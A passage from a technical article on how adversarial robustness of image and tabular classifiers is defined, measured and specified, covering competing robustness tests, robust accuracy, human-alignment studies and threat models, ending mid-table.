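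The tests agree only for the change from 10.6 to 10.35, where the model's original prediction is correct and the patient stays ill. The table covers only single changes. When the corrupted instance test is applied to a whole perturbation set, the patient at 10.2 fails it too, because the set includes the unchanged value, which the model already misclassifies.

Whether the perfect model is right at 10.1 depends on what changed. If the patient's blood value rose from 9.9 to 10.1, the patient has become ill, and the error region test gives the sensible result. If the value is still 9.9 and the instrument misread it, the patient is healthy and "ill" is a false alarm. The corrupted instance test is then appropriate, and even a perfect threshold fails it. To choose between the tests, one has to decide whether a changed input represents a real change or a recording error.

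### How far apart the tests can be

The tests can also disagree on inputs that aren't near a threshold. Diochnos and colleagues compared them on rules that output "yes" only if every condition on a list holds. Suppose the true rule has 5 conditions, and the learned rule has those 5 plus 95 unnecessary ones. In a random input, each condition independently has a 50% chance of holding.

About 50 of the learned rule's 100 conditions fail on a typical input. Someone who wants to turn its "no" into a "yes" has to change all of those, so under the prediction change test the rule looks extremely stable. Their formula for the average number of changes needed, where $|h|$ is the number of conditions in the learned rule, is

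$$\frac{|h|}{2} + 2^{-|h|}$$

which gives 50 here. Making the rule wrong is much easier. It is enough to repair whichever of the 5 real conditions fail, on average 2.5 of them. The correct answer becomes "yes", and the learned rule still answers "no" because of the superfluous conditions. Their general bound for the error region test also caps the average at 6 changes.

FIND-S, a textbook learning algorithm, can produce such rules. It starts with every possible condition and removes only those that the training examples contradict. Diochnos and colleagues point out that, for a large set of true rules, it ends up with far too many conditions. Its worst rules then appear to be its most robust by the usual measure of stability.

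### Which test to use

Testing for prediction change requires no labels, so it works on live inputs whose true class is unknown. It suits consistency requirements, such as a lender giving the same answer to two nearly identical applications. It is also the usual test for single inputs, as Wang, Webb and Rainforth (2019) note in *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification*.

Researchers mostly use the corrupted instance test for whole networks. It needs only the labels that a test set already has, and it penalises wrong answers as well as unstable ones. It suits sensor noise and other damage that doesn't change the photographed object. It becomes unreliable when the changes are large enough to alter the true class.

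The error region test matches what most people mean by a mistake, but it is rarely practical because the perturbation set of a single photograph contains more images than anyone could label. For this reason, Wang and colleagues call the test typically not measurable, and Liu (2026) does not use it in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*. The test is practical for tasks where a formula or a simulator supplies the true class, like the blood threshold above.

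Diochnos and colleagues nevertheless recommend the error region test as the definition and treat the other two as approximations of it. This seems right, because an assessor then knows what to check. A prediction change result is evidence about mistakes only if the network classified the original correctly and the change preserved the true class. A corrupted instance result requires only that the change preserved the true class.

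They also describe a stricter test from other researchers, which counts a changed input as a failure only if the network's answer differs from both the old and the new true class. The perfect model in the table passes this test, but so does the flawed model when the patient's value rises from 9.9 to 10.1 and the model misses the illness.

### Counting right answers and stable answers

Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 test images right. A complete verifier then establishes, for each image, whether any change within the radius flips the answer:

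| | Stable | Can flip | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on the original | 540 | 360 | 900 |
| Wrong on the original | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 610 | 390 | 1,000 |

Clean accuracy, the share of unchanged images that the classifier gets right, is 90%. Robust accuracy, the share that it gets right and keeps right over the whole perturbation set, is 54%. The share of images with stable answers is higher, at 61%, because it also includes 70 images for which the classifier gives the same wrong answer over the whole set.

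The robust error is everything that robust accuracy leaves out, here 46%. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split it into two parts:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

The natural error is the error rate on unchanged images, 10% in the example. The boundary error is the share of images that the classifier gets right but that lie within the radius of its decision boundary, 36% here. The two can be added because no image counts towards both. The 30 images that the classifier gets wrong and whose predictions can also flip count only towards the natural error, because the classifier already misclassifies the unchanged images.

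In this example, correcting every ordinary mistake could raise robust accuracy by at most 10 points, while moving the boundary away from correctly classified images could raise it by up to 36. Zhang and colleagues based a training method, TRADES, on this division between the two kinds of error. One term of its objective rewards correct answers, the other pushes the boundary away from the training images, and a weight sets the balance between them.

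In *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) derive the same sum for the corrupted instance test and show that the failure rate under prediction change can never exceed it. In the example, the prediction change rate is 39%, which is 7 points lower than the corrupted instance rate because it excludes the 70 stable mistakes. More stability alone can bring the prediction change rate down to zero, but it can't bring the corrupted instance rate below the 10% of ordinary mistakes.

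A supplier could truthfully describe this classifier as either "61% robust" or "54% robust". A buyer who knows only that 90% of answers are right and 61% are stable can't work out the 54% figure, because robust accuracy could be anywhere from 51% (if all 100 wrong answers are stable) to 61% (if none are).

Liu gives a formula that does connect the three quantities, for a specified change to each input instead of the worst one in a set. With accuracy $A$ and a share $A^*$ of answers that survive the change, it states that the accuracy after the change is

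$$\tilde{A} = A A^* + (1 - A)(1 - A^*)$$

after some rearranging. The first term covers right answers that stay the same, and the second covers wrong answers that change and thereby become right. For two classes, the formula is correct if right and wrong answers are equally stable, which is not so in the example (60% against 70%). Liu states it for any number of classes, provided that the data and the classifier both use all classes equally often. That is doubtful with ten classes, since a wrong answer that changes may just become a different wrong answer. It is safer to ask for the four counts in the table.

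### A useless classifier with a perfect score

A constant classifier predicts the same class for every input, so it has no boundary error. With ten equally common classes, it is right 10% of the time, so its clean and robust accuracy are both 10%. Its poor performance shows up here in robust accuracy but not in the share of stable answers, which is 100%.

Robust accuracy can be misleading when one class is rare. If 1% of patients are ill, a model that labels everyone healthy has clean and robust accuracies of 99% but never detects the illness. Evaluations should therefore report robust accuracy separately for each class, especially the rare class the system is meant to detect.

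Zhang and colleagues construct a case where robust accuracy ranks a constant classifier above a perfect one. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, divided into intervals of width ε that alternate between two classes. A perfect classifier makes no mistakes on unchanged inputs, but its robust error is 100% because every input is within ε of an interval of the other class. A classifier that always answers "positive" is wrong on half the inputs, but its answer never changes, so its robust error is only 50%.

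The radius is too large. Changes of that size alter the true class, but the corrupted instance test still counts the old class as correct. Under the error region test, the perfect classifier has no failures. A milder version of this problem occurs in standard benchmarks, although real images are not arranged in stripes.

### Counterexamples with a defensible answer

A verifier can report a counterexample in which the network's new answer is reasonable. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, by Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, shows a handwritten 0 whose altered version the network labels 6. The altered digit looks rather like a 6, so an expert might accept either answer. The paper calls such a violation a false positive because it satisfies the formal definition but an expert would not regard it as an error.

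In their definition, an expert can assign several labels to an ambiguous image. A counterexample is a false positive if the network's new class is among the expert's labels for the changed image. This is the error region test with a set of acceptable classes instead of one true class.

Since no expert could label thousands of counterexamples, Afzal and colleagues approximated an expert's judgment with a vote among other neural networks. They accepted a label for a digit if at least 3 of 9 networks chose it, and for a CIFAR-10 photograph if at least 4 of 13 did. They then ran αβ-CROWN, a leading verifier, on 1,000 random images from each collection.

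They report false positive rates of 6.9% for digits (48 of 695 counterexamples) and 1.95% for CIFAR-10 (12 of 615), each from a single network at a radius of 0.03. They tested three networks per dataset, and the digit networks at two radii. All their counts add up to 190 false positives among 3,320 counterexamples (5.7%) for digits and 75 among 2,231 (3.4%) for CIFAR-10. For individual digit networks and radii, the rate ranges from 2.8% to 8.8%.

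Afzal and colleagues also checked the vote's accuracy by eye for the network behind each headline figure. Of the 48 digit counterexamples that the vote had classed as defensible, they judged 13 to be real errors. Of the 647 classed as real errors, they judged 44 to be defensible. Those 44 and the remaining 35 from the first group make 79 false positives out of 695, or 11.4%. They report a false positive rate of 12.86%, which conflicts with these counts, but their true positive rate of 88.63% is consistent with them. The same check for CIFAR-10 gives 35 false positives out of 615, about 5.7%.

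The vote thus identified only 35 of the 79 defensible digit counterexamples. It is also a questionable substitute for an expert, because the voters are themselves neural networks, and changes that fool one network often fool others. The vote could therefore classify a real error as defensible because several networks make it.

In their last experiment, they changed the property to let the network give any answer that the vote accepts for the original image. The verifier then has to find a changed image that receives some other class. For the same digit network, manual checking found 22 false positives among 682 counterexamples, or 3.2%.

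However, the verifier proved the relaxed property, which excuses ambiguous digits, for only 307 images, compared with 294 for the standard property. On nearly every image where the network failed the standard property, it also failed the relaxed one. A defensible counterexample is therefore a poor reason to conclude that the network is robust at that image. It is better to exclude the defensible class and search again.

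### When people change their minds too

In a small study reported in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimated that about 10% of attacked images in the most common benchmark, CIFAR-10 with an L∞ radius of 8/255, no longer fit their original label. They trained a network to 74% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, which was the best result at the time. They then showed people the altered images that fooled it. For example, people disagreed with the label "horse" for one altered picture of a horse.

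People would therefore score only about 90% on the attacked images, so a network scoring 74% trails them by about 16 percentage points rather than 26. If the images that no longer fit their label are all among the 26% that the network gets wrong, they account for more than a third of its recorded failures. Bartoldson and colleagues also extrapolated from many training runs how robust accuracy grows with computing power, and their curve levels off near 90% too.

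The estimate does not apply to every network. An attack on an undefended network typically adds what looks like faint noise. Bartoldson and colleagues cite experiments showing that altered images fool people more easily when the attacker computed the changes on a network trained for robustness. Such a network has lost many of its fragile features, so the attack has to alter something that people also use. Invalid counterexamples are therefore likely to become more common as networks become more robust.

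The 10% is also not directly comparable with the false positive rates above. Bartoldson and colleagues counted images that no longer fit the old label, whether or not the network's new answer was right, and their estimate covers attacked images in general, not only counterexamples.

To gain the last points and reach 100% robust accuracy on this benchmark, a network would have to answer "horse" for images that people no longer see as horses.

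### Keeping the answer when the class has changed

The flawed diagnosis model fails to respond to such a change when a patient's value rises from 9.9 to 10.1 and the model's label remains "healthy". Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues call this fault excessive invariance in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018). They reported that deep networks are too sensitive to changes irrelevant to the task and not sensitive enough to many relevant ones. On handwritten digits and on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they could alter the class-specific content of almost any image without changing the network's internal activations.

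The next paper by Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), uses an artificial task to show that a search for flips can miss this fault completely. Each input is a point in 500 dimensions that lies on one of two spheres around the same centre, with radii 1 and 1.3. The classifier has to determine which sphere the point is on. It ignores 10 of the 500 coordinates when it measures the point's distance from the centre, but still gets nearly 100% of ordinary test points right.

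Rotating a point on the outer sphere so that more of its length falls into the ignored coordinates produces an ordinary flip. The point stays on the outer sphere, but the classifier underestimates its distance and switches to "inner". A point on the inner sphere that gains length only in the ignored coordinates eventually reaches the outer sphere, which changes its true class but not the classifier's answer. This second error is excessive invariance. Testing for only one of these errors misses the other, because flips occur only at outer points and excessive invariance only at inner ones.

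Some defences create this fault. One digit classifier rounds every pixel to black or white before the network processes the image. Most pixels are already nearly black or white, so rounding removes small changes and the classifier is highly robust in L∞. But rounding also removes grey strokes just below the cut-off. The 2019 paper shows a 1 and a 4 that look quite different to a person but become identical after rounding.

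### A correct proof of the wrong behaviour

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, measured how often the true class changes inside commonly used perturbation sets. Their algorithm compares a handwritten digit with training images of all other digits, after shifting and rotating those images slightly for a better fit. It then moves the original towards the nearest one, within the radius. Another version measures the change by the number of pixels altered, known as L0. It groups the differing pixels into clusters and changes only some of the clusters, which keeps the change small. In one case, changing 20 of the 784 pixels turned a 3 into a 5.

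They showed the results to a panel of people and counted a success if at least 70% agreed on a new label. They also made some of the L∞ changes by hand:

| Permitted change | Made by the algorithm | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| A limited number of pixels (L0) | 55% | – |
| L∞ radius 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L∞ radius 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

A radius of 0.4 on a 0–1 scale is very large. A black pixel can lighten to 0.4, and a white one can darken to 0.6. At a radius of 0.5, every image can become the same uniform grey, so a classifier robust at that radius on all test digits would have to give them all the same class.

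Tramèr and colleagues tested these images on a network with a robustness certificate. For 87% of test digits, the network was proven to assign the original's true class to every image within 0.4 of the original. The network's labels matched people's labels for 60% of the images altered by the algorithm and 12% of those altered by hand, which is close to the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits.

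The proof is correct. It guarantees that the network classifies the image as a 3 throughout the perturbation set, including where people now read a 5. The false assumption was that the true class stays the same throughout that set. The certified figure of 87% is therefore not a lower bound on correct answers within the radius. The 12% is not an error rate to expect in use, because people made these images to change the class.

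Robust networks did worse on such images than undefended ones, and they disagreed with people more as their robustness increased. Even networks trained for L∞ radii below 0.1 were more vulnerable than undefended networks. Tramèr and colleagues chose digits because strong robustness had been achieved only on those images. They expected the same trade-off on other tasks once networks became robust enough, and the altered horse from CIFAR-10 fits that prediction.

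The trade-off arises because simple distances do not match changes in meaning. Tramèr and colleagues replaced the bird in a photograph of a goldfinch with a pineapple, an L2 change of 19. Random noise of the same size leaves the goldfinch easy to recognise. A robustness requirement with a radius below 19 doesn't cover the noise, so the network may fail on it. Raising the radius to 19 or more covers the noise but also requires the network to classify the pineapple as a goldfinch.

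A better distance would solve this, but building a perfect one is as hard as the classification task. If a distance always placed an image closer to every member of its own class than to any member of another, researchers could label any image correctly by finding the nearest of ten examples, one per class, without the network. In practice, they can keep the radius small enough that people rarely change the label they give an image, and check this by showing people altered images.

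Li and colleagues include this fault in their breakdown of the error region test. Their third term, added to the natural and boundary errors, is the share of correctly classified inputs that lie near a true class boundary but not near the network's own. The patient at 9.9 is one of these inputs. They present the sum of the three terms as approximate, and it is least reliable for very good networks. For a perfect classifier, the two boundaries coincide and the error region test finds no failures, but the sum still includes every input near the boundary.

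### Do robust networks categorise as people do?

A network could avoid both robustness violations and wrong predictions near its test images and still place its class boundaries where no person would. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) investigated this with four adversarially trained ImageNet networks. The researchers searched the output of an image generator for pictures that two networks confidently assigned to different classes, such as a lion and a race car. The search covered every pair of networks and every pair of eight classes, and produced 1,008 images. Ten people from a group of sixty then chose between the two classes for each image.

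Each network agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time on the images made to target it. The majority vote of the other participants predicted a person's choice in 85.0% to 86.8% of cases, so the networks' low agreement with people was not simply due to ambiguous images. It stayed near 50% even on images for which all ten people gave the same answer.

The average agreement over the four networks has to be 50% whatever people choose, because the two networks targeted by each image give opposite answers and a person's choice agrees with exactly one of them. The experiment could still have shown that one network matched people much better than the others, but none did. In a simulation by Reznik and colleagues, a network whose predictions determined the human choices reached 85.5% to 87.9%.

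Their results for 17 other robust networks do not have this built-in average, because none of these networks was used to produce the images. The networks agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, and the best agreed 73.2% of the time. Pairs of participants agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree with participants more often, although a modest relationship could easily go undetected in a sample of 17.

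None of this counts as a robustness violation, because the networks were trained for an L∞ radius of 4/255 around natural photographs and the generated images could fall outside that radius. Reznik and colleagues point out that adversarial training does not directly specify where the class boundaries should lie beyond it. They also selected the images to make networks disagree, so the 67.3% figure is weak evidence about ordinary photographs, and they tested only networks built for this one kind of robustness.

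Adversarial training may still bring networks somewhat closer to human vision. Reznik and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on digits and CIFAR-10 that compared robust networks with ordinary ones in the same way. People in that experiment tended to agree with the robust network.

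## Choosing the input changes a classifier must withstand

A robustness figure holds only for the set of perturbations used to compute it. In benchmarks, that set is mostly chosen by convention. For example, the usual L∞ radius of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 is not derived from the conditions or requirements of a real application.

*A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) splits a robustness specification into three parts: which changed inputs are admissible, how far they may be from the original, and what counts as a failure. If a failure means a change of class, the admissible inputs and their allowed distance depend on where the inputs come from and who can alter them.

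### Chance or an adversary

Low sun, dirty lenses and typing errors occur regardless of a classifier's weaknesses, whereas an attacker searches for those weaknesses. For changes that occur by chance, one can measure how often each occurs and require a low failure rate when they occur at those frequencies. Against an attacker, the classifier's answer must stay the same on every input the attacker could produce, because the attacker needs only one failure.

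A worst-case requirement can also make sense without an attacker if the change has few degrees of freedom. A uniform change in brightness has only one, and a camera used outdoors for a year will be exposed to nearly every brightness level in its range, including the worst. Noise that varies separately in each pixel of a 32 × 32 image has 1,024 degrees of freedom, so the worst pattern almost never occurs by chance.

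Protection against an attacker often costs clean accuracy, so it matters how often attacks occur. Suppose an ordinary classifier gets 95% of normal inputs and 0% of attacked ones right, while a robust one gets 85% and 50%. If a share $p$ of inputs is attacked, the robust classifier makes fewer mistakes when

$$0.85(1-p) + 0.50p > 0.95(1-p)$$

which means $p$ above about 17%. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, reproduce a comparison of this kind between real models. One robust model was preferable to the undefended one only if at least 7.1% of inputs came from attackers using the assumed method. Another was not the best choice at any share.

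The calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful, but a single successful attack can do more damage than many ordinary errors, and attacks may become more frequent once people learn that they work. The calculation is still a useful check on a decision to give up accuracy for robustness.

### What an attacker can see and change

Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five sets of options an attacker might have:

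| Attacker's options | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input with a change nobody can detect | They found no compelling one |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input with any change that keeps its content | A pirated broadcast of a boxing match, cropped or refilmed from a screen |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that looks genuine to an observer | A disguise that defeats a face recognition camera while guards watch |
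| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Spam, or malware that still runs |
| Unconstrained input | Anything | Unlocking a stolen phone |

A pirate streaming a boxing match has to start from the original video, but a spammer can write an advertisement from scratch. The advertisement then has no original to measure a distance from, and local robustness around ordinary emails covers only a small part of the problem. The spammer can also exploit mistakes the classifier already makes by submitting ordinary inputs until one is misclassified, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Against a classifier with 95% clean accuracy, this takes 20 attempts on average. A defence that lowers clean accuracy makes this attack easier.

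Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the network's weights, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs, perhaps for a limited number of inputs, as when a social media site bans an account after its first prohibited upload. Such limits make an attacker less likely to find a violation, but they don't remove any violation from the perturbation set. They are a weak reason to choose a smaller set, since changes computed on one network often cause another to misclassify too.

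A better reason to choose a different set of input changes is that some attackers may be able to alter only the physical objects in front of a camera. Someone standing beside a road cannot set the pixel values in a car's camera, but can put stickers on a sign, cover it or turn it round.

### Describing the changes that keep the true class

The next step is to decide which of these changes preserve the true class, which depends on the task. A photograph of a truck still shows a truck when turned upside down, but a handwritten 6 becomes a 9. A change that alters the true class does not belong in the set, even if it occurs easily.

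The remaining changes need a mathematical description, so *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the distance and the radius as part of the robustness specification. An L∞ limit suits faint changes spread over all pixels, while a limit on the number of altered values (L0) suits a few dead sensor pixels. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out that a model robust to changes spread across the input may be substantially weaker against changes concentrated in a few places.

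According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), norm-bounded perturbations (those limited by a distance such as L∞ or L2) cannot model everyday changes such as differences in lighting, weather, rotation or scale. A large enough radius would include these changes, but also far too many others. For example, if a sharp edge between black and white moves sideways by one pixel, the pixels along the edge switch from 0 to 1. The L∞ radius must be 1 to cover this shift, which is large enough to include every possible image.

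For changes such as rotations and shifts, it is better to define the set by the transformation itself, for example all rotations of up to 5 degrees. This set includes large pixel differences that people barely notice and excludes small ones that a rotation cannot produce. A proof of robustness to rotations therefore does not cover faint noise. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position* that a certificate for a norm is likewise unlikely to cover rotations or shifts.

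### Setting the size

Developers can use measurements to set the size of changes that happen by chance, such as the range of brightness the camera records where the system will run. The size of deliberate changes depends on what an attacker can do without losing the content or being caught. The upper limit is the point where people start to give the altered input a different label. If operating conditions go beyond that point, the system needs a better camera or restricted use, because no classifier can recover information that the image has lost.

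If the radius is too small, a classifier can get a reassuring score for withstanding changes that hardly matter. It can pass at 8/255 and still fail when a cloud shifts every pixel by 25/255. Too large a radius makes a good classifier look fragile, and networks score better for keeping the old answer even when the object has really changed.

Testing at one radius can also lead to choosing the wrong product. Scionis and colleagues recommend comparing whole curves of robust accuracy against radius, because the curves of two models can cross. Nearly every defence they examined changed rank when they moved away from the radius used by RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models. Seventeen defences moved at least five places under L2 on CIFAR-10, and all ten models moved at least two places under L∞ on ImageNet.

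One proposed score measures the gap between a model's curve and the best robust accuracy any model achieves at each radius. It is useful for ranking research models when nobody has a particular use in mind. A buyer who knows that input changes will stay below 10/255 should look at that part of the curve instead, because the score also counts performance at larger radii.

### A runway classifier as a worked example

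Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, specified and checked the robustness of a prototype Airbus classifier meant to help pilots notice objects during taxiing. The classifier assigns a 32 × 32 pixel greyscale image to one of four classes: aircraft, vehicle, person or negative (no object). The images came from videos recorded on real flights. The classifier labelled 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly (85.3%), and Airbus does not intend to use it in a product in this form.

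The specification covers three types of change to an image $x$:

- Noise: every pixel may change separately by up to ε, so $\lVert x' - x \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$.
- Brightness: all pixels shift by the same amount, $x' = x + b$, with $|b| \le \beta$.
- Contrast: all pixels move towards or away from a mean value μ, so that $x' = \mu + c\,(x - \mu)$, with $|c - 1| \le \gamma$.

Elboher and colleagues set μ to 0.2585. They checked noise up to 0.2 in steps of 0.05, brightness up to 0.5 in steps of 0.1, and contrast up to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. They included only images the network classified correctly. The contrast results cover all 1,145 of these images, but the noise and brightness results cover 1,097 because the analysis of the other 48 ran out of time.

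| Change | Limit | Proved robust | Violation found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.05 | 235 | 325 | 537 |
| Noise | 0.1 | 14 | 829 | 254 |
| Brightness | 0.1 | 1,073 | 24 | 0 |
| Brightness | 0.5 | 958 | 139 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.5 | 839 | 306 | 0 |
| Contrast | 0.9 | 241 | 901 | 3 |
| Noise and brightness | 0.05 and 0.4 | 69 | 533 | 495 |

Elboher and colleagues conclude that the network they tested is considerably more vulnerable to noise than to changes in brightness or contrast. They find this somewhat reassuring, because outdoor lighting is hard to predict, while engineers can reduce some camera noise. However, the comparison is less informative than it looks, because every brightness shift of up to 0.1 also counts as noise of up to 0.1. The network therefore could not have done better on noise than on brightness at the same limit.

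They also link the noise test to thermal and other random noise in the camera, but the verifier searched for the worst pattern. The 829 violations would be alarming if someone could tamper with the video signal, but they do not show that a noisy camera would cause 829 errors. Estimating how many errors it would cause requires measuring the camera's noise and sampling from it.

The brightness results show the advantage of describing a transformation directly. An L∞ radius of 0.5 lets any image become uniform grey, so no accurate classifier could be robust at that radius. When brightness was treated as a separate type of change, the verifier proved robustness for 87% of the images.

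As written, the brightness formula can produce values outside the pixel scale. On a scale from 0 to 1, a pixel of 0.7 becomes 1.2 when the image brightens by 0.5. A real camera would record 1, and the picture would lose detail in its bright areas. The proof therefore covers an image that no camera can record instead of the overexposed image a camera would produce. When contrast is reduced to $c = 0.1$, all pixels end up between about 0.23 and 0.33, so many of the 901 violations at the 0.9 limit may involve images that people would also struggle to classify.

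Changes can also combine. The network was robust for 988 images when brightness alone varied by up to 0.4 and for 235 when noise alone varied by up to 0.05, but for only 69 when both varied. Dusk may well reduce contrast and increase noise together, but Elboher and colleagues could not check that combination. Changing the contrast multiplies each pixel by $c$. If noise makes the pixel variable too, the result is a product of two unknowns, which verifiers typically do not support.

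The three types leave out rain on the lens, motion blur and partly hidden objects. The test images were centred on the object, so the specification does not cover objects near the edge of the frame either.

### Customer records

Unlike the pixels in an image, the numbers in a customer record measure different things. Suppose a lender stores an applicant's age, annual income, monthly income and home ownership, each scaled to run from 0 to 1. An L∞ radius of 0.05 might let age change by four years and annual income by $10,000, as if the two were equally easy to alter. It would also allow annual income to rise while monthly income falls, and "owns a home" to change from 1 to 0.95, which has no meaning.

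The admissibility part of the specification by Dreossi and colleagues could be used to exclude customer records with invalid changes, although they do not discuss customer data. Some fields, such as date of birth, must stay the same. Others must be consistent with each other. For example, annual income should be twelve times monthly income, and years worked cannot exceed age. A yes-or-no field can only change from one value to the other.

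A verifier that ignores these rules may return a counterexample describing a customer who cannot exist, which is no reason to reject the classifier. A proof that covers all records within the radius, including inconsistent ones, is still valid for the consistent records, but it may be much harder to obtain.

The radius can also exclude mistakes that occur in practice. If a clerk swaps two digits and enters a $48,000 income as $84,000, the scaled value changes by 0.18, more than three times the radius. For accidental errors, a list of typical slips (swapped digits, a missing zero, the wrong unit, an empty field) describes the set of changes better than any distance.

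For deliberate changes, cost is a natural measure of size. If $c_i(x_i, x'_i)$ is what it costs to change field $i$ from $x_i$ to $x'_i$, and the costs add up, the set contains all admissible records with

$$\sum_i c_i(x_i, x'_i) \le B$$

where $B$ is the most that an attacker would spend. Suppose a fake payslip costs $500, a borrowed address costs $100, and a successful fraud brings in $1,000. The set then includes records with either or both of these changes. It doesn't include the purchase of a house just to appear as a homeowner. Costs can also depend on the direction of the change, which a norm cannot express: hiding a debt may be easy, while inventing a repaid loan is hard if a credit agency keeps the records.

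When choosing a model's inputs, it matters how hard each one is to alter. Gilmer and colleagues argue that even a faulty malware classifier may be useful if it relies on features that are hard for the attacker to change.

The specification has to define whether a changed field counts as a new fact or a false entry, as with the blood value that either rose or was misread. A customer who pays off a debt and one who conceals it may have identical records, but only the first has become a better risk.

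### The objection to norm balls

A norm ball is the set of all inputs within a fixed distance of the original, measured by a norm such as L∞ or L2. Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers on defences used nearly the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random input and may change it only within a norm ball. Many of these papers cited security as their motivation, but Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real system where an attacker had to obey such rules.

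The best-known example is an attacker who makes tiny changes to a stop sign so that a self-driving car ignores it. The same attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle. Signs also fall over in the wind, so the car needs to cope with missing signs anyway. Similarly, a driver who wants to avoid speeding fines could cover the number plate with fake mud instead of computing a subtle pattern for it.

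They also showed that robustness within a norm ball can imply little about robustness outside it. A defence for handwritten digits had withstood many attempts to break it at an L∞ radius of 0.3. When they let an attack change the background freely but left the digit and its immediate surroundings alone, the network's accuracy fell to 0%. In another test, they drew a line across the image at a random angle, which left the digit readable to people. These attacks used no knowledge of the network, and half of the successful ones needed six tries or fewer.

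Defenders of norm balls can reply that a classifier should at least withstand changes within a small ball. If people cannot see any difference within the ball, researchers can reuse the original label for every image in it. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge this advantage. One of them, Goodfellow, had helped introduce the approach as an easily evaluated toy problem, in the hope that solutions would carry over to other problems. Gilmer and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the solutions did not seem to have carried over so far.

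Cullen and colleagues, who are otherwise critical of robustness certificates, go further and call the size of the ball a reliable proxy for how detectable an attack is and how much it costs the attacker. The one-pixel shift and the bag over the stop sign are counterexamples. Both are very large changes in pixel distance, but the shift is hard to notice and the bag is cheap.

Robustness within a norm ball is a sound minimum test where an attacker can edit the input file directly. Such an attacker can make any change in the ball, even if larger changes are also possible, so one violation shows that the system can fail. A proof that the ball contains no violations shows only that the attacker would need a change outside it. Where the attacker cannot set individual pixels, or where there is no attacker, a classifier can fail this test and still be suitable. A stop sign detector that becomes more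 robust within the ball but misses ordinary signs more often may well be a worse detector.

Tractability is a weaker reason to use norm balls than it used to be. They are simple to write down, but computing robustness within them exactly is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast in every case. In the runway study, a successful proof took on average about 70 to 84 seconds for brightness alone, 315 seconds for noise at 0.05 and 1,887 seconds for noise at 0.1. A transformation with one free number, such as brightness, can therefore be both more realistic and easier to check. Norm balls remain useful for comparing networks and for representing attacks on digital files, but they should rarely be the whole specification.

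### Measuring the threat to the true class

Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, try to keep the convenience of a single limit while taking the true class into account. They start with a photograph of a rose hip. Noise, motion blur and stronger colours each change it by 240/255 in L∞ and leave it recognisable. Another change of the same size turns it into an image of a different class, so any L∞ radius that allows the harmless changes also allows the harmful one, as with the goldfinch and the pineapple.

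Their alternative, called projected displacement, looks at the direction of a change as well as its size. For a photograph $x$, they take training images $\tilde{x}$ from other classes and treat the direction towards each as unsafe. The threat of a change δ is

$$d(x, \delta) = \max_{\tilde{x}} \frac{\max(\langle \delta, u \rangle, 0)}{\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert \tilde{x} - x \rVert_2}, \qquad u = \frac{\tilde{x} - x}{\lVert \tilde{x} - x \rVert_2}$$

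The product $\langle \delta, u \rangle$ is the distance the change covers in the direction of $\tilde{x}$. A threat of 1 means the photograph has moved halfway towards an image of another class. If that image is 100 units away, a change of 60 units straight towards it has a threat of 60/50 = 1.2, while a change of 60 units at right angles to that direction has none. Random noise has a low threat even when it is strong, because it hardly points towards any particular image.

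If the true classes were completely known, the actual class boundary could replace the halfway point. Muthukumar and colleagues prove that a perfect classifier would then be robust at every input up to a threat of 1, so robustness would no longer conflict with correctness. In practice, they use the halfway rule with 50 training images per class, so this guarantee does not hold.

One test of projected displacement used 30 kinds of image corruption at five levels of severity, each applied to 5,000 ImageNet photographs. No L∞ limit could exclude the changes that alter the class without also excluding many harmless corruptions. A limit on projected displacement could separate most of the class-altering changes from the harmless corruptions. DreamSim, a neural network trained on human judgments of similarity, did about as well, but neural similarity measures are vulnerable to adversarial examples.

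This was a fairly easy test, because each class-altering change replaced the whole photograph with one from another class. The measure is less dependable when only part of an image matters. In one example, a change confined to the background scored 1.4, above the danger mark, while a change to the object itself scored only 0.68. When Muthukumar and colleagues restricted the calculation to the object, the background change scored 0 and the object change scored 1.78. An assessor would need that restriction for runway images, where a person may fill only a few pixels, and it depends on software locating the object correctly.

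They also tested six robust ImageNet classifiers with changes limited by both L∞ and projected displacement:

| Classifier | Robust accuracy, L∞ limit only | Robust accuracy, both limits |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 25% | 32% |
| Swin-B | 12% | 21% |
| ViT-S-ConvStem | 5% | 13% |
| XCiT-L12 | 4% | 17% |

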